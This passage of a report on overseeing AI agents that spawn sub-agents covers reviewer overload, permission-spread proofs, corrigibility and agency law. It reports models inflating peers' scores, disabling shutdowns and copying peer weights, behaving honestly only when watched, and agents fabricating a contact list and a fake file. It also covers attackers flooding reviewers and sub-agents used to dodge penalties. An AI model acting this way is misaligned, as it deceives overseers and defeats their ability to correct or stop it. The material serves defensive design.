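
where C is the number of cases the reviewer can handle before attention starts to fall. With C = 50 and 30 flags an hour, the reviewer begins to miss violations after 100 minutes and catches only one in five after three hours. Over an eight-hour shift, the average is about 43%. Of the 19 violations an hour that the filter flags, reviewers would stop about eight.

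In Turan's simulation with this capacity, 39% of dangerous actions got through when the reviewer had to check everything, but only 22% did when the filter sent 72% of actions for review. This result follows directly from the formula, which Turan assumed rather than fitted to data from people, and which leaves out recovery during breaks. It is plausible that too much review can make the system less safe, but the numbers are only illustrations.

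An attacker could exploit the same weakness by hiding one malicious action among many harmless ones. When the reviewer could check only 25 actions, a filter that sent 88% of routine actions for review let the malicious one through 40% of the time after 50 harmless actions. A filter that sent 26% worked until about 100 harmless actions. A growing tree of agents can overload its reviewers in the same way without any attacker.

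### Protecting the reviewers' attention

Reid and colleagues recommend a maximum load for each reviewer, set separately for each level of risk. To see whether a limit is right, the company can track how long cases wait, how long reviewers spend on each, and how often they overrule the agent. A reviewer who approves 300 cases in a row at ten seconds each has probably stopped examining them.

Sorting by risk, as Dayos did with its IT requests, keeps the load within the limit. Reid and colleagues would refer unfamiliar actions to people, as well as serious or irreversible ones. Some problems show up only across several actions, so *Agent-Native Applications* also lets an orchestrator request a review when costs build up or the pattern of work looks unusual. But an orchestrator can miss the same problems as its workers, so the company shouldn't depend on it alone.

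The company can test reviewers' attention by mixing seeded errors, which are violations it has made up or replayed, into the queue and counting how many the reviewers catch. If a reviewer catches 18 out of 20, their true catch rate could plausibly be anywhere from 68% to 99%, so the company has to pool results over weeks or over a team. Seeds also make violations less rare, which may itself keep reviewers alert. The software must prevent seeded actions from taking effect, even when a reviewer approves them.

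Seeded errors cover only the kinds of mistake that somebody thought of. Reid and colleagues therefore also suggest having people judge past cases with plenty of time, then comparing their answers with what reviewers decided under normal load. They would also test reviewers' understanding by asking them to reconstruct what happened in a finished task and where they could have stepped in. When several agents contributed to a decision, a standard summary of each hand-over saves the reviewer from searching all the agents' logs.

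Finally, reviewers need the power to pause agents, withdraw access to tools and reverse actions. Without it, a reviewer who discovers that the last 50 approvals were mistakes can only refuse later requests. Reid and colleagues would also reserve a share of the decisions for people, to preserve the skills that Bainbridge worried they would lose.

### How many agents can one person supervise?

Developers who work closely with coding agents run only a few at a time. Long and colleagues, mostly at Microsoft Research, interviewed 14 people who had run several agents in parallel. Eight said they usually ran three, and most ran two to four. The researchers then built a tool that planned the work and showed which agents needed attention. In a test with 16 developers on short tasks, the tool raised the rate at which they completed tasks by 63%, and they supervised about one more agent at their busiest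 moment. They didn't report significantly more control over the agents or more success in redirecting them.

One person can supervise many more robots by directing them in groups. *Can A Single Human Supervise A Swarm of 100 Heterogeneous Robots?* (Adams, Hamell and Walker, 2023) describes military field exercises in which one commander directed over 100 ground robots and drones. The commander chose a tactic, such as surveying a building, and software assigned the robots and planned their routes. Only 3.2% of 12,181 workload estimates indicated overload. However, the study had just two commanders, both trained on the system. It measured their workload and whether they completed missions, but didn't test whether they would notice one robot doing something it shouldn't.

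People can also wait until a machine asks for help. *Advice, not control* (2026), from the self-driving taxi company Waymo, reports about 70 remote assistants on duty for a fleet of 3,000 vehicles, or about 43 vehicles each. The assistants answer questions from the vehicles but don't watch them continuously, and a vehicle can reject their advice. This works only if the vehicle recognises when it needs help, and an AI agent that strays from its task without noticing won't ask for it.

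The number of agents one person can supervise depends on what the person has to do, as Tomašev and colleagues argued. The group's growth may matter as well as its size. In *Effects of Swarm Size Variability on Operator Workload*, Hunt, Landowska and colleagues (2026) had 34 people watch short clips of simulated drones and try to spot which colour of drone had vanished. Adding two drones between clips made little difference to accuracy, but adding eight or more lowered it. A supervisor whose ten agents become fifty within a minute may therefore do worse than one who started with fifty, though spotting a missing colour is a very different task from judging what agents do.

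*Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (2026) summarises research on remote supervision in which the time available to intervene was one of the best predictors of success, often a better one than experience. This is a reason to hold a risky action until somebody has decided on it, rather than ask a person to catch it in progress.

None of these studies measured how many violations a person catches among agents that create other agents. Until someone does, a company should base its limit on the number of flags its reviewers can handle, and check that limit by planting errors to see whether reviewers catch them. A fixed number of agents per person would be a poor limit, because one reviewer in the worked example could cover 1.5 agents or 137, depending on the filter.

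### When another AI system reviews

An AI reviewer doesn't get tired and can read 20,000 actions an hour. It can also consider context that a fixed rule would ignore, such as what the phone customer asked. But *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) points out that AI monitors face the same risks as the agents they monitor, such as hidden instructions in a document that both read.

Suppose the company adds an AI reviewer to look for the one violation an hour that its filter misses. If the reviewer catches 90% of violations, including 90% of those the filter misses, an average of 0.1 an hour get through. If half the violations the filter misses exploit a blind spot that both systems share, and the reviewer catches 90% of the rest, the average is 0.55 an hour, more than five times as many.

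The extra check adds a lot of work in either case. It has to cover the 19,781 actions that the filter passed, and if it wrongly flags 1% of the harmless ones, people have to review another 198 flags an hour. The company would need about twice as many reviewers to catch at most one more violation an hour. This might be worthwhile for large payments, but probably not for routine emails.

Using a model from a different family should reduce shared errors, because its developer used different training data and methods. The gain is limited, since the comparison of 350 models described earlier found that different models often give the same wrong answer. Reid and colleagues also describe a case from AI Village, a public experiment in which agents from several companies work together. OpenAI's o3 invented a list of 93 contacts. When asked to find the list, Claude Sonnet created an empty file with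 a matching name, which other agents took as proof that the list existed. Four agents spent four days looking for it, although people repeatedly told them it wasn't real.

A reviewer's independence also depends on what it sees. It should give its verdict before learning what the agent or another reviewer concluded, because models tend to adopt the views of those around them. According to Mitchell and colleagues, people agree with an AI system more often when they see its decision before forming their own, so the same precaution helps human reviewers.

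As with monitored messages, developers should keep the reviewer's scores out of the agents' training, or the agents may learn to mislead customers in ways the reviewer can't recognise.

### Models that protected other models

An AI reviewer may also approve work that it has recognised as bad. *AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models* (Kahn, 2026) reports on a study by computer scientists at UC Berkeley and UC Santa Cruz. The researchers gave a model a job at a fictional company, either assessing another model's work or managing the files that contained the other model. If it did the job faithfully, the other model would be shut down. Nobody instructed it to prevent the shutdown.

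The researchers tested GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Flash, Gemini 3 Pro, Claude Haiku 4.5 and three Chinese models (GLM-4.7, Kimi K2.5 and DeepSeek V3.1). In some trials, all seven protected the other model by raising its scores, interfering with its shutdown or saving a copy of it. Protection was strongest when the two models had worked well together before. In the most extreme result, Gemini 3 Flash disabled the shutdown of such a partner in 99.7% of trials. Claude Haiku 4.5 usually refused the job openly, which at least alerts a supervisor to the problem. Other models sometimes graded honestly when they expected monitoring and dishonestly when they didn't.

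There is good reason not to apply these rates to ordinary companies, because the researchers built each scenario around a conflict between the job and the other model's survival, and supplied a history of the relationship. Google DeepMind had found that earlier results on models resisting their own shutdown came mostly from prompts that stressed the importance of the goal. But Dawn Song, who led the Berkeley and Santa Cruz study, told Kahn that her team's prompts contained no such emphasis. Her team also saw the behaviour from Gemini 3.1 Pro in two harnesses that companies use, although the scenario was invented.

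An independent replication, *Peer preservation in LLMs*, published on the forum LessWrong, retested five of the models. It confirmed that they protect their peers, and do so more after good cooperation, but it did not consistently reproduce the original rates. The rates for GPT-5.2 and Claude Haiku 4.5 were within ten percentage points of the original, while those for Gemini 3 Flash differed by more than twenty. The original researchers also got different results when they repeated their tests of Gemini 3 Flash, perhaps because Google had changed the model. More reasoning increased protection in Gemini 3 Flash and reduced it in GPT-5.2 and Kimi K2.5.

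The replication also replaced the other model with a human employee who would lose their job after a low score. The four models in this test protected the employee about as much as they protected the other model. This is evidence against the idea that AI systems are loyal to their own kind. A simpler explanation is that models avoid causing what looks like serious harm to someone they have worked with, but neither study establishes the cause.

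An AI reviewer's verdict can depend on what the reviewer believes will happen as a result. A company can therefore ask it whether a message misleads a customer without revealing that three bad verdicts will end the agent that wrote the message. Separate software can count the verdicts and stop the agent. A new reviewer instance for each case would have no history with the agent that might lead it to protect the agent. The company should plant test errors for AI reviewers as well, and make them look like normal work, since some models behaved differently when they expected to be monitored.

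### When review capacity runs out

Human review is best for a small number of serious or unfamiliar decisions, especially where someone has to take responsibility for the outcome. AI review suits large volumes of reversible actions, where an occasional shared error is acceptable. It can also sort cases for human reviewers.

Forbidding an action makes sense when a mistake would be severe and the company can manage without the action. Software can enforce a ban only on something it can check, so the company has to ban more than the harmful cases. For example, software cannot check whether a message is misleading, but it can stop agents from writing freely about prices and let them choose among 50 approved texts. If each text took an hour to review, people could review them all in 50 hours, however many agents later used them. An agent could still send an accurate text to the wrong customer,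 and some customers would get no useful answer.

Even a well-planned review system can receive more cases than it can handle. Suppose the 1,000 agents start another 1,000 while the company still has eight reviewers. The filter now produces about 438 flags an hour, but the reviewers can decide only 240.

| What the company chose in advance | What happens |
|---|---|
| Flagged actions wait | The queue grows by 198 an hour. After three hours, a new case waits about two and a half hours |
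| The harness pauses agents | About 900 of the 2,000 agents stop, and the reviewers can keep up with the rest |
| Extra flags go through without review | About 17 flagged violations an hour take effect |

Leaving an action in the queue is safe only if the delay does no harm. A parent agent may need the result before it can continue, and an agent's permissions may expire while its request waits. Pausing agents keeps the queue from growing but can leave work half done, so the harness should first stop agents from starting others and then pause the least urgent tasks. Letting actions through without review keeps the business running and can be acceptable if someone can check and reverse them the next day.

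If nobody decides a case in time, the software applies its default. A request that expires after ten minutes may count as a refusal in one product and as approval in another. Reviewers under pressure may also approve requests too quickly to check them properly, and those actions will still be recorded as checked by a person. The company should therefore set the default for each type of action before the agents start. For example, a payment to a new recipient might wait, while a change to an internal draft goes ahead. The company should also name the person who may change these defaults during an overload, because a manager with 600 cases in the queue will be tempted to release them all.

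## What can be proved about agents that create agents?

A company would need fewer reviewers if it could prove in advance that none of its agents, however many there were, would ever get a given permission or resist a shutdown. Researchers have looked for such proofs since the 1970s, when the agents were ordinary programs. They found that no method works for every system, but that a proof is possible if the system is restricted in certain ways.

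### Can a permission spread to the wrong agent?

An access matrix is a table of who may do what. It has a row for every subject, which can be a user, a program or an agent, and a column for every object, which can be a file or another subject. Harrison, Ruzzo and Ullman (1976), in *Protection in Operating Systems*, give an example with two programs, Sam and Joe. Sam creates two files, then lets Joe run one and read the other:

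| | Sam | Joe | Code | Data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sam | | | own | own |
| Joe | | | execute | read |

Subjects change the matrix through commands. A command checks that certain rights are present, then carries out a fixed list of steps. Each step adds or deletes a right, or creates or destroys a subject or object. Starting a sub-agent with a credential would be such a command, because it adds a row and puts a right in that row.

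Harrison and colleagues asked whether any sequence of commands can put a particular right in a cell that didn't already have it. They call this a leak, but many leaks are harmless, such as when an owner shares a file. To get a useful answer, we have to remove the subjects we trust from the matrix and ask whether the others could still spread the right.

They proved that no program can answer this question for every system. The proof builds a computer out of an access matrix. It uses a Turing machine, a simple model of a computer that moves along a tape, reads and writes one symbol at a time, and changes its state according to fixed rules. Mathematicians already knew that no program can tell, for every such machine, whether it will ever reach a given final state. The construction works like this:

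1. Each subject represents one cell of the tape and owns the subject that represents the next cell, which puts them in order.
2. A subject's rights over itself represent the symbol in its cell. One subject has an extra right that marks the machine's position and state.
3. Each rule of the machine becomes a command. Suppose the machine is in state q, reads X, writes Y, and moves left into state p. The command checks for q and X, deletes both, adds Y, and gives p to the subject on the left.
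4. When the machine moves past the end of the tape, a command creates a new subject.

The right that represents the final state leaks only if the machine reaches that state. A program that could always determine whether a right leaks could therefore also determine whether any Turing machine reaches its final state, which no program can do.

Creation is essential to this proof because it lets the tape grow. If nobody can create subjects or objects, there are only finitely many possible matrices, and a program could in principle search them all. But even two agents, three files and four kinds of right allow 2^40 matrices, or about 1.1 trillion. Harrison and colleagues proved that without creation the question is as hard as any problem that a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory. Answering it therefore probably takes exponential time. They add that every real computer limits the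 number of objects, which makes the question answerable but not easy. A cap of 1,000 agents would have the same effect.

*The Foundational work of Harrison-Ruzzo-Ullman Revisited* (Tripunitara and Li) finds two errors in the 1976 paper, but neither affects the main theorem. One is in the proof for a special case in which every command has only one step, where Harrison and colleagues assumed that they could ignore deletions. Tripunitara and Li corrected the proof, and a program can still decide this case. However, the case is of little use for agents because, as *The Typed Access Matrix Model* (Sandhu, 1992) points out, a command with one step can create a subject but cannot connect it to its creator.

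### Restrictions that make checking possible

The theorem doesn't rule out proving that a particular system is safe, or finding a method that works for a whole class of systems. Harrison and colleagues stressed this, and later researchers looked for useful classes for which such a method exists.

The take-grant model is one of them. It has two special rights. An agent with the take right over another can take any right the other has, and an agent with the grant right over another can give it any right of its own. Agents can also create new agents and give up rights. An example adapted from Snyder (1980), in *Theft and Conspiracy in the Take-Grant Protection Model*, shows how creation can help a right spread. Agent A may grant rights to agent C, and C may read the contracts folder. A cannot take anything from C, and C cannot grant anything to A, so A seems unable to get C's right to read the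 contracts. But A can create another agent:

1. A creates D and gets take and grant rights over it.
2. A gives C the right to grant things to D.
3. C gives D the right to read the contracts.
4. A takes that right from D.

C had to cooperate, but a misleading message might be enough to make a language model do so.

When every object in the system is also a subject, A can get a right if some agent has it and a chain of take or grant rights connects the two, whichever way those rights point. A program can check this in time proportional to the size of the system, even though the agents may create any number of others. If parents can grant rights to their children, a parent may therefore be able to get a right that someone else gave directly to its child. This could surprise a designer who expects rights to pass only from parent to child.

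Snyder also studied theft, in which an agent gets a right without any of its original holders giving it away. An agent can steal a right only if it can first get the take right over one of those holders. The holder may help by accident, for example by handing over some other right. Snyder's method also finds the smallest number of subjects needed for a transfer. A transfer that needs five people to conspire is a fairly low risk, but five agents that run on the same model might all fall for the same trick.

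The take-grant rules are fixed, so they cannot express many of the policies a company might want. Sandhu's typed access matrix is more flexible. It gives every subject and object a type that never changes, much like the template from which a harness starts an agent. We draw an arrow from one type to another whenever a subject or object of the first type can be a parent of one of the second. Creation is acyclic if no path of arrows leads back to its starting point. Sandhu proved that a program can then decide every question about leaks, as long as rights only accumulate. The program creates one agent for each possible ancestry, applies all the other commands until no new rights appear, and looks up the answer in the resulting matrix.

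Suppose orchestrators can create managers, managers can create researchers, and researchers can create readers. With ten children per agent, one orchestrator's tree has 1,111 agents but only four ancestries, one for each type of agent. One agent can represent all those with the same ancestry, so the program has to examine only four agents. If readers could create orchestrators, there would be infinitely many possible ancestries and the program would never finish.

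An agent that creates copies of itself, like Gandhi and colleagues' recursive agent, also breaks the rule, because its type has an arrow to itself. In *The Schematic Protection Model*, Sandhu allowed such loops in an earlier system, with an extra restriction on creation that he calls attenuating. A company with a depth limit can instead remove the loop by numbering the types, so that a level-3 worker creates only level-2 workers, and so on down to level 0.

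Even in the acyclic case, the check can take exponential time as the matrix grows. Sandhu found a simplified version of the model that expresses the same policies and avoids this problem. The model also requires that rights only accumulate, whereas companies need to revoke permissions. Sandhu shows that the check can ignore a deletion if a later command could restore the right, as is usually the case. His model cannot represent a right that an agent may use only a fixed number of times, such as permission for one payment, but a company can run the check as if the right never ran out. This can only overstate what agents may get, because commands check whether rights are present, never whether they are absent. So if the check finds no leak, there is none, but some of its warnings will be false. *Safety Analysis of the Dynamic-Typed Access Matrix Model* (Soshi, 2000) later proposed a model in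 which types can change and rights can disappear.

Jaeger and Tidswell reported in *Practical Safety in Flexible Access Control Models* that, in practice, almost all safety-critical systems used limited access control models. For a company whose agents create agents, using a limited model means deciding in advance on the templates and which template may start which. If agents can write new templates with any permissions, the company may no longer be able to check where those permissions can end up.

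Such a proof covers only the rights in the matrix. Sandhu assumes that no subject can bypass the software that enforces the matrix, so the proof doesn't cover access that an agent gains by finding a working password in a file. It also doesn't cover information that agents pass on in messages, though types can help with this. In one of Sandhu's examples, Tom lets Dick read a document but wants to stop Dick's programs from copying it for Harry. Dick can open the document only through a special type of subject that cannot write to or create anything. A sub-agent that reads untrusted documents could be restricted in a similar way, but it would need one controlled channel for returning its result.

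### Does an agent have to build correctable agents?

An access matrix limits what agents can do. Other researchers have tried to make agents corrigible by giving them goals that favour accepting correction, so that safety doesn't depend only on those limits. Nate Soares and colleagues introduced the term in 2015. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) quotes them as saying that a rational agent would by default have reasons to resist being shut down or changed.

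According to *Human Control* (2023), Soares and colleagues also required that a corrigible agent create only corrigible agents. Otherwise an agent could accept its own shutdown and leave behind a child agent that refuses to shut down.

It is hard to give an agent a reason to meet this requirement. One method that Soares and colleagues examined is utility indifference. If people shut the agent down, it gets compensation in its score, just enough that it expects the same total either way. It then has no reason to prevent the shutdown or to cause it. But suppose the agent can build one of two children, and the one that ignores shutdown signals works slightly faster:

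| | Score without a shutdown | Score with a shutdown, before compensation |
|---|---|---|
| Child that obeys a shutdown | 10.0 | 1 |
| Child that ignores a shutdown | 10.1 | 0 |

The compensation raises each score in the last column to match the one beside it. The agent therefore expects 10.0 from the first child and 10.1 from the second, however likely a shutdown is. It builds the child that nobody can stop, because the compensation makes up for the score it would otherwise lose by doing so.

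*Human Control* lists two further gaps in this method. The agent has no reason to maintain equipment that it needs only during a shutdown, or to make sure it receives the right instruction. A different method, causal indifference, does better on sub-agents. Roughly, the agent takes both cases into account but cannot influence how much weight each one gets. With equal weights, the obedient child in the example would score 5.5 and the other 5.05, so the agent would build the obedient one. But *Human Control* points out that this method still gives the agent no reason to inform people properly. The agent might maintain its off-switch but not tell anyone about a problem that would lead them to use it.

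Holtman (2019), in *Corrigibility with Utility Preservation*, designed a safety layer that stops an agent from resisting changes to its goals and that the agent has a reason to protect. He proved that the layer works in a large class of model worlds, which excludes those with hostile forces strong enough to break it. Nayebi, in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, ranks an agent's aims so that deferring to people, preserving their access to the off-switch, telling the truth and having little impact all take priority over the task. Under such a ranking, the extra 0.1 in the example could not justify building the disobedient child, provided that "access to the off-switch" covers the child's off-switch as well as the parent's.

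### Penalties that a sub-agent can avoid

Stuart Armstrong, a researcher in AI safety, found a similar gap in impact penalties. These lower an agent's score when it changes the world too much, so that an agent told to make coffee doesn't take over the building to do it. One kind of penalty measures how far an action changes the agent's own ability to achieve various other goals:

score = reward for the task − λ × change in what the agent could achieve

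Suppose λ is 1, and an agent could earn a reward of 50 by taking control of all the company's servers. This would raise its measured ability from 20 to 100, so its score would be 50 − 80 = −30, and it leaves the servers alone. But it could build a child that takes control of the servers and completes the task. If the parent cannot command the child, the parent's measured ability stays at 20 and its score is 50. Armstrong also argues that even if having the child would make the parent more powerful, the child could restrict the parent until the parent's measured ability is back at 20, so the penalty would give the parent an incentive to build something that controls it.

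An obvious fix is to count the child's abilities as the parent's, but the designer must then define what counts as a child. An agent started by another through the harness clearly counts. It is less clear whether a script does, or a person whom the agent has persuaded to help. The designer could instead penalise every change in the world, whoever causes it, but almost any useful action has distant effects, so the agent might end up doing nothing.

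The argument concerns agents that pursue a score very effectively, and it doesn't show that today's language models would do this. However, developers could create a simple version of the problem in training if they penalised each agent for its own risky tool calls but not for its children's. A parent could then improve its score by delegating every risky call. Gandhi and colleagues' faulty bonus was a similar mistake. On a platform that registers every sub-agent, developers can avoid the problem by also applying each penalty to all of the agent's ancestors.

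### Can an agent prove that its successor is safe?

Suppose a parent creates a child only after proving that the child will be safe. In 2013, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff, then working with the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, described an obstacle to this plan. It arises when the child is meant to be at least as good as the parent at proving things.

Let T be a system of axioms and rules of proof that both agents use. Each agent takes an action only after finding a proof in T that the action is safe, for example that it won't delete the customer records. The parent might reason as follows:

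1. The child's code lets it take an action only if there is a proof in T that the action is safe.
2. Anything that has a proof in T is true.
3. Therefore every action the child takes will be safe.

The parent can prove the first step by reading the code, but it cannot prove the second step in T. This follows from a theorem Martin Löb published in 1955. If T can prove "if P has a proof in T, then P is true", then T can already prove P. So the parent can establish the second step for an action only if it could already prove that the action is safe. It would need a separate proof for every action the child might take, and then it would gain little from having a child that can find proofs itself.

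Löb's theorem follows from Kurt Gödel's theorem that a consistent system of this kind cannot prove its own consistency. Suppose T proves "if P has a proof in T, then P is true". Now add "P is false" to the axioms. The larger system can prove that P has no proof in T, which amounts to proving that the larger system is consistent. By Gödel's theorem, the larger system must therefore be inconsistent. Since adding "P is false" to T produces a contradiction, T already proves P.

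The child is still safe if everything T proves is true. A person who trusts T can see that, but the parent can't prove it within T.

The simplest of several proposed ways around the obstacle is to give the parent a stronger system, consisting of T plus an axiom that T's proofs about safety are correct. The parent can then trust a child that uses T, but the grandchild must use a still weaker system, and after a fixed number of generations the system cannot be weakened further. On a platform that allows three levels of sub-agents, three extra axioms are enough, so the obstacle hardly matters there, but it does matter for a system meant to keep replacing itself with improved versions.

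Another proposal, parametric polymorphism, puts a countdown of unknown length into the proofs. An agent accepts its successor's conclusions with the countdown reduced by one. Because no agent knows the countdown's length, all of them can use the same axioms, and none sees its trust in its successor run out.

A third approach replaces certainty with probability. Paul Christiano and colleagues showed in 2013 that a system can assign probabilities to mathematical statements and be almost exactly right about what those probabilities are. Logical induction, which Scott Garrabrant and colleagues published in 2016, is a procedure that learns to trust its own later beliefs, but it is far too slow for practical use.

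Too much trust causes a different problem, known as the procrastination paradox. Suppose somebody must press a button at some point, and each agent can either press it or create a successor that it trusts to get it pressed. If every agent trusts its successor, they can all pass the task on and nobody ever presses the button. This resembles the endless delegation that Ehrlich and Blackman tried to prevent with declarations, except that these agents have a proof for each step. A fixed deadline solves the problem, because the last agent before the deadline cannot pass the task on.

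A company can avoid the obstacle more simply. The parent needs step 2 only because it wants to trust all the child's future proofs in advance. The company can instead require the child to submit each proof before acting, and have a program outside both agents check it line by line. Or it can limit the child to a list of actions that the parent has already proved safe. Both options make the child slower or less flexible, and they work only for kinds of safety that somebody can define exactly.

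Current language-model agents don't prove anything before they start a sub-agent, so the obstacle doesn't explain any of the 2026 incidents. But it does limit how far each future generation of AI systems could certify the next by proof alone.

### Can correctable agents form an uncorrectable group?

Even if every parent built only corrigible children, the group might not be corrigible. *The Multi-Agent Off-Switch Game* (Agrawal, Ebadian and Hammond, 2026) proves this in a mathematical model. The model builds on the off-switch game, which Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues published in 2017 for a single agent. In that game, the agent can act without permission, wait for a person to approve or refuse, or switch itself off. The agent doesn't know how much the action is worth to the person, but the person does. Waiting is useful to the agent because the person will tend to stop a harmful action.

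People make mistakes, so the model assumes that the person approves an action of value u with probability

e^(u/β) / (e^(u/β) + 1)

A higher β means a less reliable person. With β = 1, the person approves an action worth 1 about 73% of the time and one worth −1 about 27% of the time. Suppose the agent's estimate of the value follows a bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation σ. Agrawal and colleagues proved that the agent is willing to wait exactly when

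|μ| ≤ σ² / (2β)

So an agent waits if it is uncertain enough and thinks the person is reliable enough. With σ = 1 and β = 1, it waits when μ is between −0.5 and 0.5. If β rises to 2, perhaps because the person is tired, the range shrinks to between −0.25 and 0.25. Developers could widen the range by making the agent less certain, but *ARCHES* notes that too much uncertainty makes an agent perform worse. *CIRL Corrigibility is Fragile* shows that the single-agent result can also fail if the game is played more than once, if the person isn't rational, or if asking the person has a downside.

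Agrawal and colleagues then add a second agent. A company is considering two advertising campaigns, and each agent controls one. An agent can launch its campaign even if the marketing manager would object, wait for her decision, or scrap it. If both campaigns run, they share one budget, with 40% for the first and 60% for the second, so the total profit is 0.4 times the first campaign's profit plus 0.6 times the second's. Each agent expects its own campaign to earn 0.48 and the other to lose 0.48, with a standard deviation of 1. The manager's β is 1. In each cell, the first number is what agent 1 expects the company to earn, and the second is what agent 2 expects:

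| | Agent 2 launches | Agent 2 waits | Agent 2 scraps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 launches | −0.10, 0.10 | 0.41, 0.03 | 0.48, −0.48 |
| Agent 1 waits | −0.18, 0.39 | 0.39, 0.40 | 0.49, 0.01 |
| Agent 1 scraps | −0.48, 0.48 | 0.01, 0.49 | 0, 0 |

If agent 2 scraps its campaign, agent 1 prefers to wait, because 0.49 is more than 0.48. The same is true of agent 2 when agent 1 scraps its campaign. Each agent is therefore corrigible on its own. But if agent 2 waits, agent 1 prefers to launch, by 0.41 to 0.39. If it waited, the manager might run only agent 2's campaign, which agent 1 expects to lose money. And if agent 1 launches, agent 2 prefers to launch too, by 0.10 to 0.03. In the only stable outcome, both launch without permission, although each agent would expect the company to earn about 0.4 if both waited.

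A stable outcome is a Nash equilibrium, in which no agent can do better by changing only its own choice. Agrawal and colleagues call a group corrigible if waiting together is an equilibrium and no agent in any equilibrium would prefer another action to waiting. An earlier version of the paper gives the example of two countries' cyber-defence systems, which each get a payoff of 6 if both wait and 3 if both act. Both outcomes are equilibria, so the pair counts as incorrigible under this demanding definition, even though the systems might well settle on waiting.

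### When the group stays correctable

Corrigibility does carry over to the group when the group's result is the sum of the agents' individual results. If the two campaigns had separate budgets and customers, neither agent's choice would affect the other campaign's profit. That profit would add the same amount to each of the agent's options, so it wouldn't change which one the agent prefers. Agrawal and colleagues prove that in this case agents that would each wait alone will also wait together, and the argument works for any number of agents.

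When the results of the agents' actions don't simply add together, the test for a single agent can be applied to the difference an agent's action makes once the other agent has acted. The agent will wait for approval only if this difference passes. In the advertising example, agent 1 expects a difference of 0.384 with a variance of 0.32. This is above the limit of half the variance, or 0.16, so agent 1 launches. Suppose more generally that each agent expects m from its own campaign and −m from the other. Each agent alone would wait if m were at most 0.5, but both launching is an equilibrium whenever m is above 0.3. The failure therefore occurs for any m above 0.3 and up to 0.5, including the example's 0.48.

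Agrawal and colleagues call the additive case a knife-edge because slight interactions can break it. If running both campaigns brings an extra profit of 0.15, an agent that expects 0.4 from its own campaign no longer waits, because the total of 0.55 exceeds the limit of 0.5. But an agent that expects only 0.1 would keep waiting unless the extra profit exceeded 0.4. Small interactions are therefore dangerous mainly when an agent is already close to acting without permission.

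The failure also occurs only if the human manager makes mistakes. A perfectly reliable manager would always choose the best of the options left open to her, so an agent could never lose by leaving more of them open. Better human decisions would therefore prevent some bad actions directly and also give agents less reason to act first.

The model is much simpler than a population of language-model agents. It has one person and two agents. The agents choose at the same time, cannot communicate, and know each other's beliefs, and neither can create another agent. Agrawal and colleagues say that communication or a chain of command could make the problem better or worse. The only earlier work they found on the question, *On Corrigibility and Alignment in Multi Agent Games* (Dable-Heath, Vodenicharski and Bishop, 2025), also studies two agents that can ask a person for supervision, including a case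 in which one agent attacks and the other defends.

Still, the conditions for failure are common in trees of agents. Sub-agents usually work on parts of one task, so the value of one agent's work depends on what the others do, and a shared budget adds to this dependence. Agrawal and colleagues suggest designing systems so that the combined value of agents' results is closer to the sum of their separate values, or rewarding agents for waiting together.

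The model also lets every agent act without permission. If software holds each launch until the manager has decided, the agents cannot act on their preference for launching first. They could still look for a way around the software or try to influence the manager.

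## Who answers for a sub-agent, and who can enforce rules across organisations?

Software can hold an agent's action only where someone has the power to install that software. A company has this power over its own systems. Once one of its sub-agents hands work to another company's agent, the first company may be unable to stop what happens next, and anyone harmed may not know which company to sue.

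A company that stores patient records for medical clinics might use an agent to buy new servers. That agent might start sub-agents to compare prices, check the budget and arrange installation.

### What the common law says about subagents

If the company had hired a broker for this job, agency law would apply. Agency law is the part of the common law (law that courts develop through their decisions) about one party, the agent, acting for another, the principal. Kolt, a law professor at the Hebrew University of Jerusalem, uses it in *Governing AI Agents* (2026) to work out what could go wrong with AI agents. His main legal source is the *Restatement (Third) of Agency*, an influential summary of the American rules.

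The Restatement defines a subagent as a person whom an agent appoints to do work that the agent agreed to do for the principal. The appointing agent is responsible to the principal for the subagent's conduct. If a company's broker brings in a freelancer who orders the wrong servers, the company can hold the broker responsible.

Normally an agent may not appoint a subagent. The Restatement allows it if the agent reasonably believes, from something the principal said or did, that the principal consents. An agent may also appoint one in an emergency, when it cannot reach the principal and must act to protect the principal's interests. A company could implement the consent rule as a permission to start sub-agents. The emergency rule would be riskier to copy, because an agent that wrongly believed it faced an emergency could exceed its limits. Software can usually message its owner, so most companies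 could do without the emergency rule.

All these rules apply only to persons. Under the Restatement, a principal or an agent must be a human being, an organisation, a government or some other entity with the legal capacity to have rights and obligations. Today's AI agents don't have that capacity, and Kolt says he is not arguing for applying agency law directly to them. An AI agent that starts a sub-agent therefore cannot be responsible to anybody for what the sub-agent does. The responsibility has to pass up to the company, which cannot claim the money from anybody else, as it could from the broker.

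Kolt raises several questions that agency law doesn't fully answer. Should a sub-agent report only to the parent agent that started it, or also to the person at the top? What should it do when the parent's interests conflict with the person's, given that the person probably knows much less about the sub-agent than the parent does? May an AI agent hire people? A company can settle most of these questions for its own agents, but not for agents that belong to someone else, by sending every sub-agent's log to a named employee and giving that employee's instructions priority.

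### Kolt's case against the usual remedies

Principals have traditionally controlled human agents with incentives, monitoring and penalties. Kolt argues that all of these may fail with AI agents.

Incentives work on people because people want things for themselves. An AI agent doesn't necessarily care about money, and making it care would create the conflict of interest that agency law exists to prevent. Incentives are also meant to correct disloyalty, such as a chief executive enriching himself at the shareholders' expense, but in many cases the problem with an AI agent is incompetence. This is usually why an agent gives a customer false information about an unfamiliar policy.

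Monitoring is expensive when agents work faster than people and in greater numbers. Some work, such as business decisions about running an online shop, is hard to judge even with plenty of time. Kolt sees promise in using AI systems as monitors, but warns that a failure could do more damage if people had come to rely on them. He adds that monitoring finds problems but doesn't prevent them.

Penalties do little to deter AI agents, because fines, prison and a bad reputation only deter those who value money, freedom or standing. The principal can dismiss an agent, but shutting down one in an important role may be disruptive, and a capable agent might resist. Training agents to value their freedom would make the threat of losing it a deterrent, but it would also give them a reason to resist being shut down.

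The evidence on tired reviewers and correlated errors supports what Kolt says about monitoring. His point that monitoring doesn't prevent harm applies to people or programs that read logs afterwards, but not to an enforcement point that holds a payment before the money moves. The difficulties with using incentives and penalties on agents also don't extend to the companies that build and run them, since companies care about money and reputation.

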